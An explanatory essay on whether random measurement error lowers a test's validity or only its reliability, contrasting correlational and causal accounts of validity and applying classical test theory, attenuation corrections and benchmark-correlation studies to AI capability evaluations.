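# Does measurement error reduce a test's validity or only its reliability? Correlational and causal accounts, and the reporting of error in AI capability evaluations

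## What are reliability, validity and measurement error?

Reliability and validity are the two main properties by which psychologists judge a test. Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, defines a valid test as one that measures the attribute its makers intend to measure, and a reliable test as one that measures that attribute very precisely. Measurement error is whatever makes a score differ from the value it should have. These concepts developed around school examinations and intelligence tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, proposed applying them to AI systems, and evaluators of AI models have since begun to use the statistics as well as the terms.

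Suppose a language model takes a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and scores 61%. The next day it takes the same benchmark under the same settings and scores 66%. Nobody retrained the model, so the five-point difference cannot reflect a change in what it can do. The benchmark is less reliable than one that gives the same score twice, but is it also less valid?

One common view is that random error does not reduce validity. Buros, an American centre that reviews published tests, counts systematic error as a source of invalid interpretations and random error as a source of unreliability. Many textbooks instead teach that a test must be perfectly reliable to be perfectly valid, because scores that vary randomly cannot follow the attribute closely. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's rulebook, published by AERA, APA and NCME (the American associations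 for education research, psychology and educational measurement), partly supports each side. It says that systematic errors lower validity but not reliability, and that random error limits how well scores can predict, diagnose and guide decisions. The two sides could agree on every number in the example and still disagree, because they mean different things by "valid".

### The parts of an AI evaluation

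A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a rule for combining the results into a score. An item is a single question or task with its own criterion of success. The prompt is the text that presents an item to the model, including any instructions about the form of the answer. A run is one complete attempt by a model at an item or at the whole benchmark. The grader scores the answers and can be a person, a program that compares text or executes code, or another AI model. Names vary between organisations. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial".

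The attribute is the property that a benchmark's makers want it to measure. For an AI model, this is a capability. Psychologists often call the attribute a "construct", and official guidance on AI testing uses the same word. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to settle their "measurement construct" before they run anything. Its example is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions.

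Two runs can differ because language models normally choose each piece of text partly by chance. As Anthropic points out, an agent may have a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another, so it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a model has a 64% chance of solving each item on a 100-item benchmark, independently of the rest, its scores will average 64% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a gap of five points between two runs is ordinary. If the model always solved the same 64 items and never solved the other 36, every run would give exactly 64%.

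### Observed score, true score and error

The usual way of thinking about such scatter goes back to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth took the theory of errors from physics and astronomy and applied it to the marking of student essays. As Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, recounts, Edgeworth proposed to treat the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgement and departures from that mean as errors. Later theorists turned the idea into the classical test model:

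X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the random error. Brennan (2021) calls the equation deceptively simple, because nobody can observe either term on the right-hand side. To use it, we have to define T. The classical definition is the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test, each taken under the same circumstances and independently of the others. Random error produces the spread of that one test-taker's scores around T. With people this can only be a thought experiment, since they remember, learn and tire. A language model that keeps no memory between runs comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

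Because T is the average of X, the errors must average zero for every test-taker, strong or weak, so across test-takers the error is uncorrelated with the true score. Many treatments, including Jo and Wilson (2025) in *Position*, list these properties as assumptions. But Novick (1965), in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, derived them from how the terms are constructed, given a sampling rule and a score that behaves as a random variable with finite, positive variance. The model alone is therefore very hard to refute. Data can refute the further claim that T is the attribute, which people easily assume along with the model.

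The definition of the true score, T, doesn't mention the attribute the test is meant to measure. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh point out that if we treat the true score as the attribute, every test becomes valid, because every test perfectly measures its own true score, though it is valid only for whatever its scores average out to. Even a spelling quiz labelled as an intelligence test would count as valid. AI evaluation comes close to treating the true score as the attribute. Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all current evaluations use the classical model without saying so, since evaluators average correctness over the items and take the average to be the capability.

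Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that is reliable but not valid. Model rankings barely change when an evaluator runs it twice, and it passes every check of internal consistency. But its makers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The stable true scores therefore reflect memory of particular solutions.

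Random error varies over repetitions and averages to zero, so averaging over more runs reduces it. Systematic error, also called bias, is a departure from the attribute that stays the same when an evaluator repeats the test. It is part of the true score, so extra runs do not reduce it. Suppose that the model that scored 61% and 66% would earn 58% from its capability alone, but that it met many questions in this answer format during training and this familiarity adds 6 points on every run. Its true score is then 64%, and the two runs have random errors of −3 and +2 points. An evaluator who averaged a thousand runs would arrive at 64% with great confidence, which is 6 points higher than the model's capability alone would earn.

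The bonus in this example is realistic. The International Network warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. Systematic error can also affect all models equally. For example, a lenient grader might give each model 6 points too many, which would mislead anyone interested in the level of the scores but would not change the ranking. Whether an error counts as random or systematic in practice depends on which conditions of measurement, or facets, an evaluator allows to vary between repetitions.

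### Reliability and the standard error

Reliability describes a whole group of test-takers. Suppose that many models take the benchmark and their scores, in percentage points, have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). This variance comes from the sources below, which are uncorrelated, so their amounts add up.

| Source of the differences in score | Variance | On a second run |
|---|---|---|
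| The attribute | 60 | stays the same |
| Familiarity with the answer format | 20 | stays the same |
| Random error | 20 | changes |
| Total | 100 | |

True scores contain everything that stays the same, so their variance is 80. Since true scores and errors are uncorrelated, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), here 100 = 80 + 20. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that belongs to true scores:

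reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 80 / 100 = 0.80

Differences in models' familiarity with the format raise reliability here. If the benchmark's makers found a format that gave no model an advantage, the 20 units of irrelevant variance would vanish and reliability would fall to 60/80, or 0.75, even though the scores would then reflect only the attribute and noise. The short definition of reliability as precision in measuring the attribute is therefore loose, because the coefficient concerns precision about the true score, whatever that score contains.

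Reliability is also the correlation between two runs. The two runs share T, and their errors are independent, so the covariance between them is Var(T), or 80. Each run has a variance of 100, so the correlation is again 80/100. Researchers who test humans usually have only one score per person, so they have to approximate the correlation from a single sitting. Evaluators of AI models can often run every model twice and compute it.

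A ratio without units does not tell anyone how far to trust a score of 61%. For that purpose the equation needs rearranging. Random error has the variance Var(X) × (1 − reliability), and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error in a score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.20 ≈ 4.5 points

A difference between two scores includes the errors of both. Their variances add up to 40, and the standard error of the difference, which Sijtsma gives as √2 times that of a single score, is about 6.3 points. The gap between 61% and 66% is smaller than that. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two runs of an unchanged model will differ by 5 points or more about 43% of the time. At the usual 95% level, an evaluator would need a gap of more than 12 points to conclude that the true scores differ. These figures apply one average error to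 all models, as is classical practice, but a model that solves 98% of the items has less room to fluctuate than one in the middle of the scale.

Changing the group of test-takers can change a test's reliability without changing its standard error. Suppose we remove the weakest and strongest models, and the true scores of those that remain have a variance of only 20. Random error still has a variance of 20, so each score is as precise as before. But reliability drops from 0.80 to 0.50, because true differences between models now account for only half of the variance in observed scores.

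*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much reliability can depend on the spread of true scores when the things scored are answers. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists and found that 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. Zhu then simulated a grader with the same error rate on sets of answers that differed more or less widely in quality. The reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This coefficient, KR-20, estimates reliability from how consistently the parts of a single test go together, not from the correlation between two runs, but it depends on the spread of true scores in the same way. To interpret a reliability of 0.80, a reader therefore needs to know which models the evaluator compared.

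### Three accounts of validity

The classical model defines reliability but not validity, and the meaning of "validity" has changed over the past century. Borsboom and colleagues trace it from Truman Kelley, who in 1927 took the question of validity to be whether a test measures what it purports to measure. Psychometricians later treated validity as a correlation between test scores and some criterion, such as college grades. By 1989, Samuel Messick was treating it as a property of how people interpret a score.

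Current accounts of validity fall into three families. Correlational accounts hold that a test is valid to the degree that its scores correlate with the attribute or with a criterion. Random error reduces this correlation, an effect psychometricians call attenuation. The causal account holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Use-based accounts apply the word "valid" only to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, such as choosing which of two models to deploy, and not to the test itself.

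## Why does random error lower validity on correlational accounts?

Random error raises or lowers scores regardless of capability, so it weakens the correlation between scores and capability. The classical model is enough to calculate by how much.

### The attenuation formula

Suppose a group of models takes two tests, with observed scores X and Y and true scores T₁ and T₂, and the random errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the observed scores, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T₁, T₂).

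A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Random error doesn't change the covariance, but it adds variance to each test, so we divide the same number by larger ones. The definition of reliability tells us how much larger: the standard deviation of the true scores equals that of the observed scores times √reliability. If we write the covariance as the true-score correlation times the two true-score standard deviations, and divide by the observed ones, we get the attenuation formula:

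observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 and their true scores correlate at 0.90, a researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.67 (0.90 × √(0.80 × 0.70)).

Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, show how random error can make consistent results appear to conflict. They imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people to measure the correlation between perceptual speed and general mental ability. One reports a correlation of 0.45 and the other 0.30, a difference far too large to attribute to chance in samples of that size. But the first researcher used tests with a reliability of 0.90, while the second saved time by using shorter tests with a reliability of 0.60. With those reliabilities, a true-score correlation of 0.50 would produce both results.

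The formula also implies that a test's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, because neither a true-score correlation nor a criterion's reliability can exceed 1. At a reliability of 0.80 the limit is 0.89, and at 0.50 it is 0.71. This limit is the reason for the textbook claim that only a perfectly reliable test can be perfectly valid. The limit holds only if the errors are independent. If one grader's mistakes push a student's scores on both tests in the same direction, the observed correlation can be too high.

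Suppose the criterion in the running example is the attribute itself, which contains no error. The attribute accounts for 60 of the 100 units of variance in the scores, so the scores' correlation with it is √(60/100), or 0.775. Averaging over several runs shrinks only the 20 units of random error.

| Runs averaged | Random error variance | Total variance | Reliability | Correlation with the attribute |
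|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 5 | 85 | 0.94 | 0.840 |
| Endless | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.866 |

Averaging four runs restores most of the validity lost to random error. Without any random error, validity would be 0.866 rather than 1, because scores also depend on familiarity with the answer format. Under the attenuation formula, random error lowers validity from 0.866 to 0.866 × √0.80 = 0.775, where 0.80 is the reliability.

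### The same benchmark among closely matched models

Suppose an evaluator uses this benchmark only on models that are close in ability, so that the attribute variance drops from 60 to 15. The variance from familiarity with the format and the variance from random error stay the same, so the total variance is now 55. Reliability falls from 0.80 to 35/55, or 0.64, and the correlation with the attribute falls from 0.775 to √(15/55), or 0.52.

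Random error causes only part of this drop. Even with unlimited runs, the correlation would be only √(15/35), or 0.65, because familiarity now makes up more than half of the true-score variance. A validity coefficient, like a reliability coefficient, therefore describes a test in a particular population. With the same items, a benchmark may separate small models from large ones very well but be a poor guide to which of the five leading models is best.

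### Observed scores or true scores?

Someone who holds that validity is a correlation must still choose between 0.775 and 0.866 as the validity of the benchmark in the running example. The literature supports both values.

Borsboom and colleagues explain how the lower figure came to count as validity. Nobody designs an intelligence test to measure college grades, so theorists replaced such criteria with the unobservable attribute and kept the correlation. Validity then became the correlation between observed scores and that attribute. On this reading, random error lowers validity because it multiplies the correlation by √reliability.

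The higher figure fits a rule from Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook that a score measures an attribute if its expected value rises with the attribute. The expected value of a score is the true score, so on this reading validity depends only on how true scores relate to the attribute, and random error does not affect it. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.10 could be as valid as one with a reliability of 0.95.

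Random error therefore lowers validity only on the observed-score version of the correlational account. That version matches practice, since observed scores are the only ones anybody has, and the "validity coefficients" in test manuals are correlations of observed scores. The true-score version keeps reliability and validity separate, but on it a test can count as valid even when a single score from it is nearly worthless. In 2003 Borsboom and colleagues thought that neither logic nor data could settle what "measures" means here, and that the meaning of validity was therefore partly a matter of choice. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, and the causal account he came to prefer does not define validity as a correlation.

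### Should researchers correct for attenuation?

If we know both reliabilities, we can rearrange the formula to estimate what the correlation would be without random error. We divide the observed correlation by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y). Schmidt and Hunter argue that researchers should make this correction routinely, because theories concern attributes rather than particular tests.

Schmidt and Hunter have good answers to several common objections to correcting correlations for measurement error. Critics complain that corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1, which no real correlation can do. Schmidt and Hunter reply that this is ordinary sampling error, since about half of the corrected estimates should land above 1 if two tests measure the same thing. Others object that correction widens the confidence interval. It does, by exactly the factor of the correction, but averaging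 over studies removes sampling error and can never remove attenuation. Requiring a respectable reliability such as 0.70 does not help either, because the correlation between two tests at that level is still 30% lower than it would be without measurement error.

Random error always shrinks the correlation between two variables, but in a regression with several predictors it can raise or lower a predictor's weight, so skipping the correction can mislead in either direction. Schmidt and Hunter describe a study of job performance in which verbal, spatial and quantitative ability each seemed to improve on the prediction from general mental ability alone. After correction for measurement error, the weights for all three were zero. The specific tests had improved the prediction only because they also measured general ability, which the general test measured imperfectly.

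Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2002), in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs*, reject the routine use of the correction. They mainly object that Schmidt and Hunter treat true scores as if they were scores on the attribute. The correction recovers the correlation between true scores, which contain every systematic error in the test. They add that the classical model is poorly suited to testing whether a test measures one thing or several, and that researchers who want to correct for error should use modern models that represent the attribute separately.

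Two variations on the running example show how much this matters. Suppose that two benchmarks measure the same capability in different answer formats, and that familiarity with one format is unrelated to familiarity with the other. Each has the usual variances of 60 from the capability, 20 from format familiarity and 20 from random error. They share only the 60 units from the capability, so they correlate at 0.60, and correction for their reliabilities of 0.80 raises this to 0.75. The correct value is 1, since the capability is the same, so correction improves the estimate but leaves it too low. Now suppose instead that the benchmarks measure two unrelated capabilities in the same format. They share only the 20 units from familiarity, so they correlate at 0.20. Correction makes this estimate worse by raising it to 0.25, when the correct value is 0.

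As a partial remedy, Schmidt and Hunter advise researchers to choose a reliability coefficient that counts as error everything they regard as irrelevant, including whatever is specific to one test. For instance, two scorers of a projective personality test may agree with each other at 0.70, but if different people score different versions of the test on different days, the correlation may be 0.30 or less. In the example of one capability tested in two formats, this advice means using the correlation between formats, 0.60, as the reliability, which makes the corrected value exactly 1. But an evaluator can justify that choice only by already knowing that both formats measure the same capability, which is itself a question of validity. In the example of unrelated capabilities tested in a shared format, the broader coefficient makes the result even more misleading, raising the correlation from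 0.20 to 0.33.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh are therefore right about what the corrected correlation means, but their criticism is no reason to leave correlations uncorrected when the question is how true scores relate. An evaluator comparing two studies with different numbers of runs should correct for the resulting difference in random error. An evaluator who wants to know how well one run ranks the models should keep the uncorrected figure, because the corrected one describes a hypothetical test without random error.

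### The attenuation paradox

The formula suggests that making a test more reliable can only raise its correlation with the attribute. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described cases where it lowers the correlation, and named the effect the attenuation paradox. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993) recounts that Harold Gulliksen had found the effect nine years before Loevinger and then left it out of his own textbook.

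*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) gives an explanation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1946. If all the items on a test were equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. Such a test would have no random error, but it could only divide people into two groups.

The table quantifies this for a benchmark of 100 equally hard items, which a model of average capability solves half the time. We assume that capability is normally distributed across models and that the chance of solving an item rises with capability along a cumulative normal curve. The first column shows how sharply the items separate models, from almost pure luck in the top row to no luck in the bottom row.

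| Chance that a model one standard deviation above average solves an item | Reliability | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 62% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 84% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Reliability rises all the way down the table, but the correlation with capability peaks and then falls. When items involve some luck, a strong model solves more of them than a fairly strong one, but without luck both models score 100. Items of varied difficulty would restore the differences in score without restoring the noise.

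The paradox is consistent with the attenuation formula. The correlation with the attribute is the true-score correlation times √reliability, and changing the items changes both. In the last row, reliability is perfect, but the true scores take only two values and so capture the capability crudely. Averaging over more runs of the same benchmark cannot cause this, because it doesn't change any model's true score. The problem arises when a benchmark's makers select items for consistency, because that favours near-identical items.

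Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, objected that an ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it is the wrong measure when the relation is curved. The paradox shrank but did not disappear with a curvilinear coefficient. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. Tucker, who had worked out the theory, still advised test makers to err toward reliabilities that were too high.

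### Networks of expected correlations

So far the attribute has served as a criterion, but nobody can observe an attribute and correlate scores with it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed using a theory of the attribute instead. Such a theory predicts how the attribute relates to other attributes and to things we can observe. They called the system of laws describing these relations a nomological network. To validate a test, researchers derive the correlations its scores should show if it measures the attribute, and then check them.

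In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results suggest that the test measures anxiety rather than ambition.

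Random error makes predicted correlations harder to find. If theory predicts a correlation of 0.60 and both measures have a reliability of 0.50, researchers will see about 0.30. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when a predicted correlation fails to appear, either test or the theory may be at fault. Defenders of the theory can then blame unreliability. Random error also makes predicted absences of correlation easier to find. Suppose the anxiety test really did reflect social class, with a true-score correlation of 0.40. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.30, the observed correlation would be about 0.20. A study of 50 people would probably report no significant relationship, which could hide the influence of social class on the test.

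Cronbach and Meehl also suggested expressing validity as the share of the variance in test scores that comes from the attribute. In the running example this share is 60% for one run and 75% for endless runs, so random error lowers it too. In practice they expected to find only upper and lower bounds. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity is supposed to exclude, then at least 16% of the test's variance is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with a task that calls for creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. The share is therefore between 36% and 84%. If all three measures had a reliability of 0.80, correcting for random error would raise the correlations to 0.50 and 0.75. For the true scores, the lower bound would then rise to 56% and the upper bound would fall to 75%.

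They did not treat consistency as good in itself. They noted that if the theory describes a broad attribute, high internal consistency (close agreement among all the items) "may lower validity".

### Correlations between AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this method to AI. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores depended on following an answer format. They then labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers say it measures. Benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks with different labels should agree less.

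The capability benchmarks passed only half of this test. They correlated with one another, but reasoning benchmarks correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. When summarization was left out, the average correlation was the same within labels as between them. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, and many of the correlations within the refusal and bias labels were close to zero or negative.

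When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by an AI from all the rest, a shared scoring method strongly predicted how well two benchmarks agreed, while a shared concept did not help predict it at all. Likewise, scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues do not correct their correlations for unreliability, although they sampled every model at a temperature of 1, a setting at which answers vary from run to run. Some of the weak correlations could therefore be due to attenuation. The effect should be small for a long benchmark. The study used up to 1,000 items per benchmark, and a score on 1,000 right-or-wrong items varies between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability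 is about 0.99. But the study's sample of MATH, a set of competition problems, has only 30 items, so the standard deviation between runs could be as high as 9 points and reliability as low as 0.73. Reliability can also be low when the models hardly differ on a benchmark. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, it could be as low as about 0.78 even with 1,000 items.

Their check on the rankings does little to settle this. They compared ten of the benchmarks they kept with results from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, and found an average rank correlation of 0.74. But the two studies shared only three models, so without ties each rank correlation could take only four values.

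A separate analysis of individual answers is better evidence that random error is not the whole explanation. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers for each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, using either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved the predictions more for safety benchmarks with a shared label than for capability benchmarks with a shared label. If random error alone had caused the low correlations between safety benchmarks, fitting an extra ability to that error would not have improved the predictions. Random error is an even less plausible explanation for the effect of scoring method, because it can shrink a correlation but cannot make benchmarks with the same kind of grader resemble one another. This effect resembles the earlier case of two unrelated capabilities tested in one format, and correcting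 for attenuation would only make it larger.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025), analyses the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Kearns treats each score as the result of a few underlying capabilities, which partly depend on the size of the language model, plus an error term for whatever is peculiar to that subtask. Principal component analysis, a popular alternative, has no error term, so it counts everything peculiar to a subtask as capability. When Kearns used both methods to predict scores on subtasks that had not been used to fit them, the method with an error term had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

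The error term in this model mostly reflects features specific to each subtask, such as awkward wording, that would recur if someone repeated the test. It is therefore not random error as classical theory defines it. The scoring program took the answer option to which each AI model gave the highest probability, so sampling could not make the answers vary from run to run. All 19 subtasks are also multiple choice, so any general skill at that format counts as capability.

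Kearns found that the subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after a statistical adjustment for model size. The drop may mean that much of the apparent agreement between benchmarks reflects size rather than any particular skill. But some of the drop may be attenuation, because the adjustment, like choosing closely matched models in the running example, removes real differences between models and leaves the error as large as before. Estimating how much would require reliabilities for the adjusted scores.

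## Why does random error leave validity intact on the causal account, and does that view hold?

On the causal account, a test's validity depends on what produces its scores, which we cannot learn from a correlation alone. According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. An intelligence test would fail to meet them if intelligence did not exist, or if it existed but had no effect on the scores.

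The second condition requires only that differences in the attribute cause differences in scores. Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. The attribute also need not be the only cause. If one model outscores another partly because it is more capable and partly through luck, capability has still contributed to the difference in scores.

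### Validity and validation

Borsboom distinguishes validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the research done to find out whether the test has it. Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, compares this to the difference between a true belief and a justified one. A test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, and a test can turn out to be invalid despite strong evidence in its favor. On this view, many of the textbooks' kinds of validity are kinds of evidence. "Predictive validity", for instance, means checking whether scores predict something of interest. Similarly, if the correlations expected from Cronbach and Meehl's networks appear, researchers have some reason to think that a test is valid, but the match does not make it valid.

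Random error can hide the predicted correlations, but losing this evidence doesn't change what causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues also think validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, rather than correlations with other attributes. For a mathematics benchmark, that would mean finding out whether a model works through a problem or recalls a published solution. The benchmark's correlation with another mathematics benchmark cannot show this.

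### Three arguments against correlation

In his dissertation, which includes an early version of the article, Borsboom argues that validity cannot be a correlation, even with the attribute itself. One of his arguments starts from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1946 remark that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. In the social sciences nearly everything correlates with everything else, at least slightly, so by that standard every test would be valid to some degree for nearly every attribute. Causation seems more selective, since not everything causes everything else.

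Another argument against equating validity with correlation uses the example of a thunderstorm. Readings of the thunder's loudness will correlate almost perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, since both depend on the strength and distance of the electrical discharge. If validity were correlation, a sound meter would be a nearly perfect measure of light. Schmidt and Hunter accept conclusions of this kind because they hold that two perfectly correlated constructs are one construct with two names.

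Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, adds a practical reason not to call this measurement: the correlation lasts only as long as the shared cause drives both quantities. Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate across language models because larger models do better at both. A developer who trains one model further on code may improve its coding without changing its mathematics score. Anyone using the mathematics score to measure coding would miss the improvement.

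The most important argument about random error uses a metre stick. If nobody makes a mistake, its readings correlate perfectly with the lengths of a varied set of rods. If the rods are all the same length, the correlation disappears. (Borsboom puts it at zero, but strictly it is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero.) On a correlational account, the stick would therefore not be valid for these rods, even though it measures each of them correctly. The causal account avoids this result because its condition is hypothetical, namely that the readings would differ if the rods differed in length.

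A defender of the correlational account could reply that a validity coefficient only describes a test in a particular population. That reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody can say whether a metre stick measures length until someone has chosen the rods. The causal account also makes validity depend on circumstances. As Larroulet Philippi points out, a mercury thermometer stops working below the temperature at which mercury freezes, and researchers do not assume that an anxiety scale that works in France will work in Chile. But on the causal account, validity in a new setting depends on whether the attribute still affects the scores there, not on how widely the test-takers differ.

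### When noise leaves a test valid

Reliability depends on how much test-takers differ, and for Borsboom "the problem of reliability is distinct from the problem of validity". On his account, a test can be valid but very unreliable, and the square root of its reliability is not an upper limit on its validity.

Two models in the running example could be equally familiar with the answer format but differ in capability by one standard deviation, or 7.7 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the stronger model has an 89% chance of scoring higher when the evaluator runs each model once, and a 99% chance when the evaluator averages four runs of each. Averaging also raises the correlation between scores and capability, but on the causal account the benchmark is valid both before and after, because the difference in capability causes the same 7.7-point difference in expected scores.

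The stronger model may still score lower on a particular run. Eronen's definition of a cause, which comes from the philosopher James Woodward, allows for this. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change either the value of Y or its probability distribution, provided that the intervention affects Y only through X. Capability therefore causes scores if an increase in capability would change the probability distribution of scores, whatever the score on a particular run.

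The same definition shows when noise destroys validity. Suppose a faulty grader judges some answers correctly and decides the rest by coin toss. Two models take a 100-item benchmark. One solves each item 80% of the time and the other 40%.

| Share of verdicts that the coin decides | Expected scores | Chance that the stronger model scores higher on one run | Runs of each model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
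| 0% | 80% and 40% | almost 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 65% and 45% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 90% | 53% and 49% | 71% | 13 |
| 99% | 50.3% and 49.9% | 52% | 1,250 |
| 100% | 50% and 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The third column counts a tie as half a win, and the last gives the number of runs at which the expected gap is twice its standard error. When the coin decides 99% of the verdicts, a single run gives almost no evidence about which model is better. The benchmark is still valid on the causal account, because capability still affects the scores. Only the last row, at 100%, is invalid, because nothing a model does there can affect its score.

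Borsboom defends this sharp distinction by separating the question of whether a test measures the attribute from the question of how well it does so. The first has only a yes-or-no answer. The second concerns reliability, bias and similar qualities, which psychometricians already have good methods to study. A single degree of validity would have to combine these qualities, and Borsboom sees no principled way to weigh them. For example, intelligence might account for more of the variance in one test than in another, but the first test might be biased against women and the second only less reliable. It is even harder to say whether an intelligence test is more valid for intelligence than an extraversion scale is for extraversion.

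Borsboom treats bias the same way as random error. If scores on an intelligence test also depend on English vocabulary, and some ethnic groups are less familiar with it, the test is biased against them but may still measure intelligence. In the running example, the 6 points that one model gains from familiarity with the answer format do not make the benchmark invalid either. The causal account therefore agrees with the common view that random error does not lower validity, but not that systematic error does, because its reasoning applies equally to both.

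### How much must the attribute affect the scores?

The causal condition does not specify how many differences in the attribute must affect the scores, or what else may affect them. Larroulet Philippi rejects both the strictest and the most lenient readings.

On the maximal reading, a test is valid only if all differences in the attribute cause differences in scores and nothing else does. Any random error then destroys validity, because it is a difference in scores that the attribute did not produce. When a language model samples its answers, for example, the software's random numbers also affect the score. Even the best intelligence test would be invalid, since motivation, concentration and mood all affect performance. A test with a finite number of questions would also fail, because it cannot register every small difference in a continuous attribute, and so would a medical test that misses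 a few cases of a disease.

The attenuation paradox shows that the two halves of this condition can also conflict. If all the items are equally hard, removing random error helps ensure that only the attribute affects the scores, but it also stops most differences in the attribute from affecting them.

The philosopher Matthias Michel has proposed a similar requirement for measures of consciousness. Their results must correlate with consciousness and must not correlate systematically with anything independent of it. Larroulet Philippi considers this nearly as strict as the maximal reading. The word "systematically" may allow pure noise. If so, the requirement would match the common view that bias makes a test invalid and random error does not. But hardly any real test is free of bias, so hardly any would be valid.

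The minimal reading requires only that some differences in the attribute cause some differences in scores. Larroulet Philippi considers this the most plausible interpretation of Borsboom and colleagues. On this reading, random error leaves a test valid unless the scores are all noise. But the reading also makes some absurd tests valid. Suppose that intelligence slightly raises people's incomes through a long chain of causes, and that people with higher incomes travel more for pleasure. Intelligence is then a cause of leisure travel, so any valid survey of leisure travel is also a valid intelligence test. By the same reasoning, school tests validly measure what pupils ate for lunch, the air pollution that day and the temperature, because all of these can affect scores.

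Borsboom accepts conclusions of this kind. Someone might measure the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce. If a gardener has just mown half the lawn, Borsboom says, the height also validly measures where the mower has been. Researchers who want to measure one attribute must therefore hold the others constant or block their effects.

This concession undermines part of the case against the correlational account. If a test is valid for everything that affects its scores, however slightly, it is valid for a very large number of attributes, which was the complaint about Guilford's remark. Borsboom also argues that a bathroom scale does not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80. But height affects weight, so on the minimal reading the scale does validly measure height. A benchmark score would likewise be a valid measure of the random numbers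 the software drew during the run.

### Validity and overall quality

Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the leisure-travel survey seems invalid only because people confuse a valid test with a good one. On their account, the survey is a valid but extremely poor intelligence test. They want to change how researchers use the word "valid", so a clash with current usage does not refute them.

Larroulet Philippi answers that a reform should bring some benefit, and sees none in this one. Researchers value measurements because they support sound conclusions, and a valid test of very poor quality does this no better than an invalid one. The reform could also cause confusion, because people call a test "valid" to express approval. Critics who now call a test invalid because it is biased would have to call it biased but valid.

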